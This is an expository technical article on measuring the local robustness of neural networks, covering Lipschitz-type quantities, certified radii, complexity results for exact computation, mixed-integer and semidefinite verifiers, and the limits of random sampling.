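# Estimating the Local Robustness of Neural Networks by Sampling, Adversarial Search and Bound Propagation

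## How much a network's output can change near one input

The local robustness of a neural network is the stability of its output around a given input. For example, a network that classifies photographs of road signs gives each photograph a score for each kind of sign. Changing each pixel by a shade or two often changes these scores considerably. Researchers found in the 2010s that a surprisingly small change is enough to alter the decision for most images in the standard vision datasets, as Hein and Andriushchenko recount in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017). An input with such a change is called an adversarial example.

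Measuring local robustness means finding the largest effect that any small change to the input can have on the output. Trying every small change is impossible, so practical methods compute lower or upper bounds on this maximum. Random sampling and adversarial search (which deliberately looks for a damaging input) evaluate the network at particular points, and each point gives a lower bound. Bound propagation, of which alpha-CROWN is a well-known example, passes ranges of possible values through the network layer by layer and gives an upper bound. These results are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity, and the literature uses the term "local Lipschitz constant" for at least three different quantities.

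### The network, the norm and the ball

A neural network takes a list of numbers x = (x1, ..., xd) and passes it through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and, except in the output layer, applies an activation function to each resulting number. In a ReLU network, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is one such unit together with the weighted sum that feeds it. Since every part of the network is linear except for the switch at zero, the network is piecewise linear. The input space divides into regions, and on each region the network is a linear function plus a constant. The regions meet at kinks, where the input to some neuron's ReLU is exactly zero.

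A norm measures the size of a perturbation δ, the difference between the altered input and the original. The max norm is the largest absolute entry of δ, the Euclidean norm is its straight-line length, and the 1-norm is the sum of its absolute entries. The perturbation ball is the set of all inputs within distance epsilon (ε) of the given input x0 in a stated norm. For an image, a max-norm ball allows every pixel to shift by up to ε at the same time, whereas a 1-norm ball limits the sum of the absolute shifts to ε, so one pixel can shift by the full ε only if the others stay unchanged.

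### Three measures of change

Take a network with a single output f, an input x0, and the perturbation ball B of radius ε around x0. Three quantities describe how much f can change there:

V = max |f(x) − f(x0)|, over all x in B

C = sup |f(x) − f(x0)| / ‖x − x0‖, over all x in B other than x0

L = sup |f(x) − f(y)| / ‖x − y‖, over all pairs of different points x, y in B

"Sup" stands for supremum, the smallest number that none of the values exceeds. V, the local variation, is the farthest the output can move from its central value. C, the centred ratio, is the output change per unit of distance, always measured from x0. L, the local Lipschitz constant, is the same kind of ratio measured between any two points in the ball. For a network with several outputs, a norm of the output difference replaces the absolute value.

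All three quantities have been called the "local Lipschitz constant". *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for V, which involves no division by distance. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) uses it for C, and *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) uses it for L, which is the usual sense in mathematics. As the ball shrinks, C tends to what mathematicians call the calmness modulus, which is based on ratios taken from one fixed point. *Lipschitz behavior of the robust regularization* (2008) presents it alongside the stricter Lipschitz modulus.

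The quantities stand in a fixed order:

V/ε ≤ C ≤ L

For every x in the ball, the definition of C implies that the output moves by at most C·‖x − x0‖, which is at most C·ε because ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε. Therefore V ≤ C·ε, which proves the left half. The right half holds because L is a supremum over all pairs of points, including those with x0 at one end.

Both inequalities can be far from equality, as two functions of one number x show on the interval from −1 to 1, with centre 0 and ε = 1. The function g(x) = min(10|x|, 1) rises to 1 within a distance of 0.1 from the centre and then stays flat. Its output changes by at most 1, so V/ε = 1, but on the rising part the ratio of output change to distance from the centre is 10, so C and L are both 10. The function h(x) = 10·ReLU(|x| − 0.9) stays at 0 until |x| reaches 0.9 and then rises to 1 at the ends of the interval. On the rising part, the ratio measured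 from the centre is 10 − 9/|x|, which is largest at the ends, where it equals 1. So V/ε = C = 1, but the ratio between two points on the same rising part is 10, so L = 10. A small ReLU network can compute either function exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and min(z, 1) = z − ReLU(z − 1).

Dividing a bound on the output by ε therefore does not give a bound on C or L. Suppose a method proves the exact bound that g stays within 1 of its central value. Dividing this by ε gives 1, which is a tenth of the true C and L. If the formula for g had 1,000 in place of 10, the result would be a thousandth of their true value. However, any output change observed between two points in the ball, divided by the distance between them, is a lower bound on L, and any proved upper bound on C or L, multiplied by ε, is an upper bound on V.

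Let V(r) be the local variation on the smaller ball of radius r. Then C is the supremum of V(r)/r over all radii r from 0 to ε. Output bounds can cap C, but only if they cover all these radii and shrink in proportion to r near zero. A curve of output change against radius gives more information than a single slope. Dölz, Multerer and Palma (2026) argue this in *Beyond Lipschitz* for the modulus of continuity, which is the largest output change between any two points at most t apart, as a function of t. L is the largest ratio of this modulus to t. One of their examples is tanh on the interval from −100 to 100. Its Lipschitz constant of 1 would allow a change of 200 from end to end, but the actual change is less than 2.

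### A network small enough to solve by hand

The following network has two inputs and two hidden neurons:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − x1

The last term carries the first input straight to the output (a skip connection). Let x0 be the origin, where f = 0, and let the perturbation ball be the max-norm ball of radius 1, which in two dimensions is the square with corners at (±1, ±1). The signs of the two neurons' inputs leave four cases:

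- If x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0, both neurons pass their inputs on, and f = 2x1 − x1 = x1. The two conditions together mean x1 ≥ |x2|.
- If x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 < 0, only the first neuron is active, and f = x1 + x2 − x1 = x2. Here x2 ≥ |x1|.
- If x1 + x2 < 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0, only the second neuron is active, and f = x1 − x2 − x1 = −x2. Here −x2 ≥ |x1|.
- If both sums are negative, both neurons output zero, and f = −x1. Here −x1 > |x2|.

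In every case, f(x1, x2) = max(|x1|, |x2|). The graph is an upside-down pyramid with its tip at the origin.

On the square, the range of f is [0, 1], so V = 1. Since f(x) is the max norm of x, the ratio of f(x) to the distance from the origin is 1 everywhere, which gives C = 1. By the triangle inequality, the norms of two points differ by at most the norm of their difference, so L ≤ 1. Since L ≥ C, L is also 1. All three measures equal 1 on this network, so any other estimate is an error of the method that produced it.

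### Why L is the largest gradient norm

Comparing all pairs of points in a ball is computationally infeasible, but calculus lets us use the gradient at single points instead. The gradient ∇f(x) lists the rates at which the output changes as each input number changes alone. A short step v changes the output by about ∇f(x)·v, the sum of the products of matching entries. The largest such change over all steps of norm at most 1 is the dual norm of the gradient. For steps measured in the max norm, the largest change comes from moving every coordinate by 1 in the direction of its rate's sign, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute rates. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the dual of the 1-norm is the max norm. The choice of norm makes a large difference for images. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, and if the output changes at a rate of 0.01 in each of them, the dual norm is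 about 0.55 for Euclidean perturbations and 30.72 for max-norm ones.

For a differentiable function f on a ball, L equals the largest dual norm of the gradient there. L cannot be larger because the change in f from y to x is the accumulated effect of the gradient along the straight line between them. Each stretch of the line contributes at most its length times the largest dual norm on the line, so the ratio of the total change to the distance cannot exceed that norm. L cannot be smaller because, from a point where the dual norm is at or near its largest value, a short enough step in the steepest direction gives a ratio as close as one likes to the dual norm at that point.

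The first half of the argument needs the straight line to stay inside the region, so *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) requires the region to be convex. Without convexity, a function can equal 0 on one interval and 1 on a separate interval, so that it changes between them even though its gradient is zero on both. Balls are convex, so the condition holds here. The largest value must be taken over the whole ball, because the gradient at x0 alone gives no guarantee. For example, the gradient of the function h is zero within 0.9 of the centre, but L is 10.

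ReLU networks are not differentiable at their kinks, and they often have more than one output. Jordan and Dimakis used the Clarke Jacobian to extend the theorem to both cases. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, with one row for each output. Near a kink there are always points where the network is differentiable. The Clarke Jacobian at the kink is the set of all limits of the Jacobians at such points as they approach it, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For a single ReLU at zero, the slopes nearby are 0 and 1, so the set is the interval [0, 1]. At a smooth point, the set contains only the ordinary Jacobian. Jordan and Dimakis proved that, for every Lipschitz continuous function, L is the largest norm of any member of these sets over the region.

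In the running example, the gradient is (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) or (−1, 0), depending on the case. The absolute values of its entries always sum to 1, so L = 1 again. At the origin, where all four regions meet, the Clarke Jacobian is the diamond with these four gradients as its corners, and no point in the diamond has a larger sum. In general, a norm over such a set is largest at a corner, and each corner is a limit of gradients at smooth points, so kinks never raise L above its value over the smooth points.

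The Clarke Jacobian is useful in practice because it specifies which gradients are valid at a kink, where software can return an invalid one. Backpropagation, the standard program for computing gradients, uses the chain rule, which is only guaranteed to work for smooth functions. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x and so has slope 1 everywhere. PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0 and therefore returns 2 at x = 0. A search for the largest gradient that reached this point would report a Lipschitz constant of 2 instead of 1. This error requires more kinks to cross at one point than the number of inputs would normally allow, and Jordan and Dimakis proved that the weights that produce such networks have measure zero. For all other networks, the chain rule with any slope between 0 and 1 at each kink returns a member of the Clarke Jacobian. *Efficiently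 Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) also uses the Clarke Jacobian and derives upper bounds on L by enclosing it.

### From a slope to a safe distance

A classifier computes a score f_j(x) for each class j and predicts the class with the highest score. Let c be the class predicted at x0. For every other class j, the margin is m_j(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x). The prediction can change only where some margin falls to zero.

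Suppose L_j is the local Lipschitz constant of the margin m_j on a ball of radius R around x0. A perturbation δ with norm at most R lowers the margin by at most L_j·‖δ‖, so

m_j(x0 + δ) ≥ m_j(x0) − L_j·‖δ‖

and the right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is less than m_j(x0)/L_j. The rival with the smallest quotient sets the limit, which gives the certified radius, a distance within which the predicted class provably cannot change:

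r = the smaller of R and min over j of m_j(x0)/L_j

The radius must be capped at R because L_j bounds the slope only inside the ball of radius R, and the margin could fall sharply just beyond it. Hein and Andriushchenko proved this guarantee for differentiable classifiers, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) extended it to ReLU networks. Replacing L_j with an upper bound gives a smaller radius that is still valid, but the proof fails if L_j is underestimated.

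Hein and Andriushchenko also maximise the result over R, and the function h from above shows why. Let the margin be 0.5 − h(x), which reaches zero at |x| = 0.95. With R = 1, the Lipschitz constant is 10 and the certified radius is 0.05. With R = 0.9, the margin is constant on the ball, so the quotient is infinite and the cap gives a certified radius of 0.9. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that good real classifiers are likewise nearly flat over large regions with sharp transitions between them, so a global constant reflects the transitions even when they lie far from x0. In their experiments, the local bounds on the constant were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

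The Lipschitz constant should be computed for the margin rather than for each score separately. If f_c(x) = 10x + 1 and f_j(x) = 10x, each score has slope 10, and adding the slopes gives a radius of 1/20, but the margin is 1 everywhere, so no perturbation changes the class. If only a Euclidean Lipschitz constant L for the whole score vector is available, the safe distance is the margin divided by (√2·L), because moving two scores in opposite directions can shrink the margin by up to √2 times the length of the change in the score vector. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form for other norms.

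Because every perturbation starts at x0, the centred ratio C of the margin can replace L in this argument, and it never gives a smaller radius. To show that the class cannot change inside a given ball, it is enough that the local variation V of each margin is smaller than that margin's value at x0. For the margin 1.5 − g(x) on the interval from −1 to 1, V is 1, which is less than 1.5, so the class cannot change anywhere in the interval. Dividing by L certifies a radius of only 1.5/10 = 0.15. A steep dip in the margin greatly weakens a certificate based on slopes, but if the dip is shallow, a certificate based on output bounds still holds.

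A certified radius is a lower bound on the minimum adversarial distortion, which is the distance from x0 to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. The distance from x0 to any adversarial example is an upper bound, so the true value lies between the best certificate and the best attack. For linear classifiers, the margin divided by L equals the minimum distortion, as Hein and Andriushchenko note. The two are also equal in the running example if one class has the constant score 3/4 and the other has the score f. At the origin the margin is 3/4 and L = 1, so the certified radius is 3/4, and the class changes as soon as max(|x1|, |x2|) exceeds 3/4. On most networks, the margin divided by L is smaller than the minimum distortion, because the margin does not fall at its steepest rate all the way to the boundary. Even an exact radius measures only stability. Brau and colleagues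 point out that if the prediction at x0 is wrong, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

### Worst case and average case

V, C, L and the minimum adversarial distortion all describe the most damaging perturbation, however rare. Average-case (or probabilistic) robustness is the probability that the prediction stays the same under a random perturbation drawn from a stated distribution. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) contrasts this probability with the usual worst-case questions: whether an adversarial example exists in the ball, how large a ball can be without containing one, and which point in the ball does the most harm.

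Two inputs can both fail the worst-case test but differ greatly in average-case robustness. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, compare a point where 99% of the neighbourhood keeps the right class with a point where 1% does. Neither is robust in the worst case, but almost any random perturbation of the second causes an error. In the two-class version of the running example, a point drawn uniformly from the square of radius 1 has the same class as the origin with probability (3/4)² = 9/16, while the worst-case test at that radius shows only that the class can change.

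Real networks can be highly robust to random noise and still fail under adversarial attack. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy under strong adversarial attacks was 0.0%. Under uniform random noise of radius 0.03, the images it had originally classified correctly kept their class 97.64% of the time on average. The same architecture after adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples as training data, scored 99.63% on the noise test and 46.34% against AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. The two networks therefore differ by two percentage points on the noise test and 46 under attack. Noise does more damage at larger radii. At radius 0.12, the ordinary network kept its class 47.07% of the time, compared with 94.85% for the adversarially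 trained one.

Zhao argues that the probability is more useful in benign settings, where it is enough to keep the risk of failure below a threshold. This is reasonable for sensor noise with a known distribution. But the probability depends on assuming the right distribution, and it does not help against someone who chooses the perturbation. A certified radius covers every perturbation inside it, whatever the source. Methods that use random draws can also aim for this kind of worst-case guarantee. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, and Zhao notes that its aim is to certify a radius within which no perturbation can change the outcome.

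## Kinds of guarantee, and why exact answers are expensive

A figure for V or L is hard to use without knowing on which side of the true value it can lie. The available methods produce five kinds of output:

- A proved lower bound rests on a concrete example: a point in the ball where the output differs from f(x0) by the stated amount, or a pair of points with the stated ratio. The true value is at least this large and may be much larger.
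- A proved upper bound rests on an argument that covers every point in the ball. The true value is at most this large and may be much smaller.
- An exact value is a lower and an upper bound at once.
- A probabilistic statement holds with a stated probability, say 99%, over the random draws that the method makes. It may concern only the share of the ball on which the class stays the same, and then it leaves open what happens on the rest.
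- A heuristic estimate can lie on either side. For example, Jordan and Dimakis class CLEVER, which extrapolates from sampled gradients, as a heuristic, and in their tests it fell below the true L on some networks and above it on others.

The directions reverse when the quantity of interest is a safe distance. The certified radius is the margin divided by L, so a lower bound on L gives no safe radius. In the running example, the points (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.25) have outputs 0.5 and 0.25 and lie 0.5 apart in the max norm, so L ≥ 0.5. If the rival class again has the constant score 3/4, the margin at the origin is 3/4. Dividing this margin by 0.5 gives 1.5, which is capped at 1, the radius of the ball, but the class already changes at a distance of 3/4. Dividing by the valid upper bound L ≤ 2 instead gives 3/8, a safe radius that is half the true distance.

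A large lower bound on L does not disprove robustness either, because the steep part may lie where the margin is large. Disproving robustness requires a point in the ball that the network assigns to a different class.

### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier checks whether a given property holds for every input in a region. For local robustness, the property is that the predicted class keeps the highest score throughout the ball. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that an incomplete verifier may also return "unknown" because its bounds are too loose to confirm the property. Suppose the property is that f stays below 1.5 on the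 square in the running example, which is true because the maximum is 1. Of two sound methods, one that can only prove f ≤ 2 returns "unknown", and one that can prove f ≤ 1.2 confirms the property.

An adversarial attack is only trivially sound, because it never certifies robustness. If it finds no counterexample, one may still exist.

A complete verifier can also compute V to any accuracy by binary search. If V lies between 0 and 2, checking whether the output change stays within 1 on the whole ball halves the range, and ten such checks narrow it to about 0.002. Searching over the radius instead gives the minimum adversarial distortion. Because so few checks are needed to find V, a complete verifier cannot be much faster than an exact method for V, and in practice it often hits a time limit before it finishes.

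### Where the cost comes from

Since the gradient is constant on each linear region, a computer could in principle find L by listing all the regions that the ball meets. The difficulty is how many there are. Take a network with one hidden layer and no added constants, whose output is the plain sum of its neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(a1·x) + ... + ReLU(an·x)

At a smooth point, the gradient is the sum of the active neurons' vectors a_r. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) shows that the Euclidean L of this network over all inputs is the length of the longest vector you can get by adding up some of a1, ..., an. With 300 neurons, there are 2^300 subsets, or about 10^90.

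They proved that deciding whether this length reaches a given threshold is NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem (one whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) would yield one for every problem in the class NP, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible. Restricting the question to a ball around the origin does not make it easier, because every linear region of this network is a cone with its tip at the origin, and even a tiny ball meets all of them. Virmaux and Scaman had already proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) that computing L is NP-hard for general networks with one hidden layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that checking robustness directly is also NP-complete for ReLU networks.

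The time needed to compute L can depend on the norm. The network above is input-convex, meaning that all weights after the first layer are non-negative. For such networks, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a polynomial-time method for computing L over all inputs when perturbations are measured in the 1-norm. With d inputs, this method solves 2d linear programs, while the paper's method for the max norm solves 2^d.

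Having few inputs also helps. One hundred neurons in a single hidden layer cut a two-dimensional input space into at most 5,051 regions, few enough to enumerate easily. In general, with d inputs, a hidden layer of n neurons cuts each existing region into at most about n^d pieces, so the time for k hidden layers grows roughly as n^(kd). Froese and colleagues proved that this brute-force enumeration is essentially the best possible if the exponential time hypothesis holds. The hypothesis is that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time, where 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment makes a logical formula of three-part clauses true.

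Depth alone can make the problem hard. The function ReLU(2x) − 2·ReLU(2x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it k times in a row gives a zigzag with about 2^k linear pieces from only about 2k neurons. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) uses this function to prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation of L within a factor below 22/21, even for deep networks with a single number as input.

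### Why approximation is hard too

Jordan and Dimakis proved a much larger factor for networks with many inputs. Let f be a ReLU network with d inputs and one output. Under the exponential time hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation of L within a factor of order d^(1−c), for any constant c > 0. This holds for perturbations in the max norm and in the 1-norm. Since c can be as small as one likes, the excluded factor is almost as large as d itself. (Their text describes d as the size of the network's encoding, but the construction has one input per vertex of a graph and several weights per edge, so the number of inputs is the safer reading.)

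The proof starts from the maximum independent set problem. Given a graph, which is a set of vertices with edges between some of them, the task is to find the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two. Approximating the size of this set is one of the hardest approximation problems known. Jordan and Dimakis turn any graph into a network whose L equals that size:

1. Each vertex i has an input x_i. The network first passes it through ψ(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1, which equals x between −1 and 1 and is flat outside that range.
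2. Each vertex i also has a neuron. If the vertex has k neighbours, the neuron adds ψ(x_i), subtracts ψ(x_j) for every neighbour j, and subtracts a threshold just below k + 1. It is active only if x_i is close to 1 and all the neighbours' inputs are close to −1. Two neighbouring vertices therefore never have active neurons at the same time, and the active neurons always form an independent set.
3. The output adds up the neurons, each divided by its k + 1. Each active neuron then contributes at most 1 to the 1-norm of the gradient. The contributions never cancel, because all the active neurons that depend on a given input push its rate in the same direction.

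For a path of three vertices, with edges 1–2 and 2–3, the largest independent set is {1, 3}. Setting x1 and x3 just below 1 and x2 just above −1 activates the neurons of vertices 1 and 3. Their gradients are (1/2, −1/2, 0) and (0, −1/2, 1/2), which add up to (1/2, −1, 1/2). The 1-norm of this sum is 2, the size of the set. A good approximation of L would therefore approximate the size of the largest independent set equally well. For 1-norm perturbations, Jordan and Dimakis add an input that feeds every neuron. The slope in that input is proportional to the number of active neurons.

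Froese and colleagues report a stronger result that assumes only P ≠ NP. For networks with two hidden layers, approximating L within any factor is NP-hard. Deciding whether such a network outputs zero everywhere is already hard, and any multiplicative approximation of L would answer this question, because L is zero exactly when the output is constant. Approximating the maximum output over a region with flat sides, such as a max-norm ball, is also NP-hard within any factor, so the difficulty applies to output bounds as well as slopes.

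These theorems rule out a fast algorithm with guaranteed accuracy on every network. A fast algorithm could still be accurate on the networks people train, whose weights need not resemble an encoded graph. The theorems are also compatible with fast upper bounds that are valid but sometimes very loose, and with exact algorithms that usually finish before their worst-case running time.

The difficulty of computing an exact answer also depends on the size of the ball. Jordan and Dimakis take the whole input space as their region, but the steep points in their construction all have coordinates between −1 and 1, so their argument also covers the max-norm ball of radius 1 around the origin. A small ball around a typical input can be much easier. If only k neurons are unstable there, at most 2^k combinations of active neurons are possible. If none are unstable, the network is linear on the ball and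 a single gradient gives L.

### LipMIP: the gradient as a mixed-integer program

Jordan and Dimakis's exact method, LipMIP, turns the search for the largest gradient norm into a mixed-integer program, which maximises a linear expression under linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. Solvers take exponential time in the worst case but are often much faster.

The program first encodes the forward pass. Each ReLU has a switch a, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. Let z be the neuron's input, and suppose that a preliminary pass of interval bounds has shown that z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The inequalities z ≤ u·a and z ≥ l·(1 − a) tie the switch to the sign of z. Four more make the neuron's output y equal to a·z:

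y ≥ z − u·(1 − a)

y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

y ≥ l·a

y ≤ u·a

The upper two constraints force y = z when a = 1, and the lower two force y = 0 when a = 0. A stable neuron needs no switch variable.

The program then encodes the chain rule with the same switches. It starts from the output weights and works back through the layers, multiplying by the weights and setting the entries of inactive neurons to zero. Setting an entry to zero or keeping it is again a switch times a bounded number, so inequalities of the same form apply. The norm can be encoded too, because |v| = ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v). The solver looks for an input in the region and a matching set of switches that maximize the norm of the gradient. For almost all networks, the chain rule returns only members of the Clarke Jacobian, so the result is exactly L.

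In the running example, the switches a1 and a2 belong to the neurons with inputs x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and the gradient is (a1 + a2 − 1, a1 − a2). All four settings are possible on the square, and each gives the gradient a 1-norm of 1, so LipMIP returns L = 1.

If the switches may take any value between 0 and 1, the program becomes an ordinary linear program, which is fast to solve. Jordan and Dimakis call this LipLP. Its answer is a proved upper bound, because every solution of the original program is still allowed. In the running example, both switches can be 1/2, which makes the gradient (0, 0). But the encoding of the absolute value also contains switches, and once these are relaxed, the variable that stands for |v| can be as large as 1 for any v between −1 and 1. LipLP therefore returns 1 + 1 = 2, twice the true L.

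Stopping LipMIP early also leaves a valid upper bound, because the solver keeps a proved cap on the optimum and lowers it as it runs. On small networks trained on synthetic data, the full computation took 60 seconds on average. Stopping once the gap between the cap and the best solution found was at most 100% took 15 seconds and gave a bound 70% too high. Stopping at a gap of 10% took 51 seconds, almost as long as computing the exact value, and gave a bound 9% too high.

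LipMIP works only on small networks. Jordan and Dimakis ran it on networks with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons, trained to tell handwritten ones from sevens. On max-norm balls of radius 0.1, it took an average of 69 seconds on a desktop computer, with a standard deviation of 70 seconds. They think it is unlikely to scale to large image classifiers and is mainly useful as a reference for measuring the error of faster methods.

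Computation takes longer with more classes because each rival class has its own margin. For networks with 100 classes, solving for each margin separately took 98 seconds on average. Combining the margins in a single norm cut this to 6 seconds, but the resulting constant was nearly five times as large.

### Later formulations and tests of exactness

LipMIP handles the 1-norm and the max norm, which linear inequalities can express. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (Sbihi, Jan and Couellan, 2024) allows quadratic expressions in the program, so it can also handle the Euclidean norm. It formulates one program that gives an upper bound on L and another that gives a lower bound, and proves that the two optimal values are equal for almost all networks.

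The upper program lets a neuron whose input is exactly zero count as either active or inactive, so it can overstate the slope at a kink, just as backpropagation can. The lower program avoids this by requiring every neuron's input to be at least a set distance from zero, so it only uses gradients from inside a linear region. If that distance is too large, it misses narrow regions. For example, ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) is steep only between −1 and 1, so a required distance above 1 excludes the whole steep part, and the lower bound drops from 1 to 0. Sbihi and colleagues did not test their programs numerically.

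An upper bound from any method is exact if some input attains it. Ebihara and colleagues found a way to check this for V in the Euclidean norm, on networks with one hidden layer. They compute the upper bound by semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation over matrices that solvers handle efficiently at moderate sizes. In one form of the problem, the matrix represents the products of all pairs of unknowns, which are the input's coordinates and the neurons' outputs. A matrix that comes from an actual input has rank one, meaning it is the product of a single column of numbers and its own transpose. The semidefinite program drops this condition, so its optimum may exceed V. If the optimal matrix has rank one anyway, the bound is exact, and the matrix's entries contain a worst-case input in the ball.

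Ebihara and colleagues applied the test to a digit classifier with 500 hidden neurons, too many for the solver, so they kept only the unstable neurons. Neurons that stay inactive on the ball contribute nothing, and those that stay active can be merged into one linear map. For a ball of radius 0.1 around an image of a 2, only 26 neurons remained, and the smaller network had the same outputs on that ball. The solver took 2,289 seconds and returned a bound of 0.1416. The optimal matrix had rank one, so this bound equals V. Because it is below 0.1485, the smallest margin divided by √2, it proves that no input in the ball changes the class. If the optimal matrix has a higher rank, the result is still a valid upper bound, but the test does not show how far it lies above V.

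## What random sampling of the neighbourhood can show

Random sampling is the simplest way to estimate how much the output can change near x0. For the local variation V, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw N points independently from the perturbation ball, usually with equal probability everywhere.
2. Compute the output change |f(x) − f(x0)| at each point.
3. Keep the largest change. Call it V_N.

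Dividing each change by the distance from x0 before the third step gives an estimate of C, and drawing pairs of points gives an estimate of L. The method uses only the network's outputs, so it works for any architecture, even if the weights are secret.

V_N cannot exceed V, because every sampled point lies in the ball, and adding samples never lowers V_N. In the running example, f(x1, x2) = max(|x1|, |x2|) on the square of radius 1, and a uniform sample has an output of at most t with probability t². All 100 samples stay at or below t with probability t^200, so their expected maximum is 200/201, or about 0.995, compared with a true maximum of 1. For C, a single sample is enough, since the ratio is 1 everywhere.

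A sampled value is a guaranteed lower bound, so it can also show that a claimed upper bound is wrong. Dölz and colleagues computed the largest ratio of output change to input distance over pairs of data points and compared it with the output of ECLipsE, a method for computing upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant. They report that ECLipsE's value was too low on four of their networks.

### The guarantee behind the sampled maximum

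Samples also support a statement about the points that nobody drew. Choose a small share η of the ball, and consider the points with the largest output changes that together make up this share. If at least one sample lands among them, V_N is at least as large as the smallest change in this top group, so at most a share η of the ball has a change larger than V_N. The statement can fail only if all N samples miss the top group, which happens with probability (1 − η)^N. Therefore, if

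(1 − η)^N ≤ δ

then, with confidence at least 1 − δ, at most a share η of the ball exceeds the observed maximum. Solving for N gives

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − η))

For η = δ = 0.001, the right-hand side is about 6,904.3, so 6,905 samples are enough.

The formula does not depend on the number of inputs or on the network. It comes from robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers for systems with uncertain parameters. Exact worst-case analysis is often NP-hard there too, and *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* (2008) describes the probabilistic approach as a way to avoid this difficulty. *Constrained Optimal Synthesis and Robustness Analysis by Randomized Algorithms* (2008) credits the rule to Khargonekar and Tikku and to Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, and adds that no smaller N is sufficient. Engineers often accept a much larger η than 0.001. *Randomized and robust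 methods for uncertain systems using R-RoMulOC* (2016) analyses controllers for the DEMETER satellite with η = 0.1 and δ = 10^−6, for which the formula requires only 132 samples.

The guarantee puts no limit on the output change inside the remaining share η. Suppose the output is constant except on one millionth of the ball, where it rises by 1,000. Then 6,905 samples miss this region with probability 99.3% and give V_N = 0. The output change does exceed 0 on at most 0.1% of the ball, as guaranteed, but V is 1,000.

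When there are many inputs, a region can also be wide in every coordinate yet fill only a small share of the volume. In 784 dimensions, a cube with sides 99% as long as the max-norm ball's fills 0.99^784 of the ball, or about 0.04%. So a guarantee with η = 0.001 still allows the output to exceed V_N throughout a cube of that size.

The share η also depends on how the points are drawn. In the running example, drawing only corners of the square gives the exact maximum on the first draw, while drawing from a narrow bell curve around the origin gives mostly values near zero. The same formula applies to both, but each guarantee holds only for the distribution that was sampled.

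Finally, δ applies to one ball at a time. Someone who repeats the test around 10,000 images with δ = 0.001 should expect up to ten of the resulting statements to be false.

### A sum of 784 inputs

Let f be the sum of 784 inputs, the number of pixels in a 28-by-28 greyscale image. Let x0 be the origin, and let the ball have radius 0.1 in the max norm. The output is largest when every input equals 0.1, so V = 784 × 0.1 = 78.4.

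A number drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.1/√3, or about 0.058. The variances of independent numbers add up, so the sum of 784 of them has a standard deviation √784 = 28 times as large, or about 1.6. With so many terms, the sum closely follows a normal distribution, and the largest of a million normal draws typically lies about five standard deviations above the mean. A million samples therefore give V_N ≈ 8, about a tenth of the true maximum.

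Drawing more samples barely helps. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that a sum of independent bounded numbers is far from its mean. Here it shows that a single sample reaches half of V with probability at most e^−98, or less than 10^−42. Sampling only the corners of the ball raises the standard deviation to 2.8, and the largest of a million samples is then about 14. In general, V grows in proportion to the number of inputs d, but the typical sampled value grows only with √d, because random changes to different inputs mostly cancel.

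Sampling can work well even with many inputs, when a large part of the ball produces outputs near the maximum. For example, if f is the largest absolute value among 784 inputs, a single uniform sample has an expected output of 784/785 of the maximum. The sum is near its maximum only when nearly all inputs are near their limits with the same sign. Trained networks contain many weighted sums, so sampling can work poorly for them too.

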